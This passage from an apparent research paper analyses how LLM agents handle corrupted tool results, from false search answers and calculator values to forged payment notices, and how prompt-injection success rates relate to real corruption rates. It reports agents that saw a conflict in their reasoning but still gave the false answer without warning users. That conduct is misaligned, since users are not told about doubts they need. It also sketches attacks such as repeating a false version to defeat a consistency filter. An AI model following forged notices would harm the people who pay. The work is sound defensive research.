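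With 70% corruption, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. Qwen gained mainly on questions it could answer without evidence, since rejecting a false result helps only if the agent has something better to use instead.

The filter's perfect record also depended on the experiment drawing the two versions independently, so that two false ones rarely agreed. An attacker who controlled the source would return the same false version twice, and the filter would accept it.

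### Three explanations for a mismatch

Agents discount too little, check too rarely and often do worse with false feedback than with none. The model allows at least three explanations:

- **A wrong estimate of reliability.** The agent updates sensibly but assumes that its tools are almost always right.
- **No belief state.** Nothing in the agent summarises the evidence, so its actions depend on features such as the wording and order of the text.
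- **A belief that does not govern action.** The agent registers that a result is probably false but uses it anyway.

Each explanation implies a different response to the same tests.

| Explanation | The agent learns the source's true error rate | The same evidence arrives in different words | The agent gives a probability before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reliability | Actions become nearly correct | Actions stay the same | Too much trust, and the action fits it |
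| No belief state | Actions change unpredictably | Actions change | The answer varies with the wording |
| Belief does not govern action | The stated belief changes more than the action | The stated belief stays the same | A sensible answer, but the action does not fit it |

Yang and colleagues' experiment with reliability labels comes closest to the test in the first column. They labelled a source as poor, and adoption barely fell. This suggests that a wrong estimate of reliability is not the whole explanation, at least for web search. However, agents may have doubted the labels because they arrived in the same tool output as the false answers.

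General warnings had a mixed effect. An instruction to compare search results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also reduced accuracy with true results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Most of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. That model seems to have relied less on all search results, as if its estimate of ε had risen without any improvement in recognising false ones. An instruction to verify conflicting results with more tool calls worked better for arithmetic, where adoption fell from 40.2% to 30.4% with no loss of accuracy.

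The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence that an agent can act against its beliefs. Yang and colleagues examined arithmetic runs in which the agent gave the false answer. Qwen3-30B-Think had mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 87.9% of these runs and the right value in 73.0%. For the larger Qwen3-235B-Think, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so in 12 of 173 runs.

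A model may mention the right value without believing it. It might work out the right answer but report the calculator's number because it trusts the calculator more than its own arithmetic. Its mistake would then be in judging which source is more reliable. The count of conflicts also included remarks about rounding and formatting, so some conflicts may not have been real doubts.

The instructions may also have contributed. Agents with a calculator were told to use it, and some may have understood the task as reporting its output. Six models adopted a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the calculator, but 1.8% of the time when the same number appeared in the prompt as information from the user. The models may trust calculators more than users, which is often sensible, but the comparison does not isolate trust because the second set of prompts also removed the calculator and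 the instruction to use it. For web search, moving the false information into the prompt made almost no difference.

Yang and colleagues found more informative evidence inside the models. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three open models just after the calculator returned its first result. The classifiers separated true from false results almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993 to 1.000). The models therefore contained information about the error, though they may not have used it.

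To test whether this information could affect behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity in the direction associated with false results. With a moderate push, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false answers, gave more correct ones, and remained just as accurate when the calculator was correct. This is the best evidence that a model can have useful information about an error and normally fail to use it. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer false answers, but their accuracy did not improve in the same way, so the push may have disrupted their answers without helping them use the evidence better.

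The explanations could all be partly true, and how much each contributes probably differs between models and tools. A tester could separate them for the payment agent by combining the earlier probability and paraphrase tests and telling the agent that attackers control 10% of inboxes. An agent that still answers 0.83 after a forged notice and acts accordingly has ignored that rate. One that answers 0.32 but pays the new account immediately does not act on its belief. If the answer moves between these values when the tester rewords the email, the agent probably has no stable belief.

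Some runs should leave out the question about probability, because asking it could change the agent's behaviour. In the mathematics tests, a single request to reconsider raised Haiku's accuracy from 72.4% to 100%. The stated probability may also differ from whatever drives the action, as it did in the Tiger problem.

### Attack success rates and the corruption rate

Developers sometimes report how often indirect prompt injection succeeds against a new model in its system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. It may seem natural to use this figure for ε, but the two numbers measure different things. If D is the tester's collection of attacks, then:

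attack success rate = Σ over ν of D(ν) × Pr(agent does what the attacker wants | π, ν)

Every case in this calculation contains an attack, so the result doesn't show how often attacks occur. The chance of harm from one source is ε multiplied by the success rate of the attacks that real attackers use. With a success rate of 1%, an agent would do what an attacker wanted about once in 1,000 sources if ε were 0.1 and once in 100,000 if ε were 0.001, but its system card would be the same in both cases.

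A success rate does not determine the observation kernel either. The kernel gives the probability of each honest and forged message in each true state of the world, whereas a test set contains whatever messages the tester chose. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* accordingly describes its results as "controlled stress-set rates, not deployment prevalence". Tests of injected orders also provide little evidence about forged notices, which contain no orders.

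The chance that an attack succeeds at least once also grows with the number of attempts. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures, as in the adaptive email attacks described earlier.

The choice of denominator can change which model looks safest. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger models on 90 search questions. Their main measure includes only runs in which the agent received the false answer. The last column below is based on all 90 questions.

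| Model | Runs that received the false answer | Adopted, if received | Adopted, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest rate on the first measure and ties for the lowest on the second. Grok 4.6 has the lowest rate on the first and the highest on the second. The first measure more closely reflects how an agent handles a false observation, while the second also depends on how often the agent encounters one.

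The company would have to examine a random sample of its real sources to estimate ε. If it audited 300 inboxes and found no attacker, it could be 95% confident that ε was below about 1%, assuming it detected every attacker and the threat did not change afterwards. It should sample inboxes rather than notices of new accounts, because an attacker who always sends a notice would account for about 15% of notices at ε = 0.01. A sample of notices would therefore make corruption look 15 times as common as it is.
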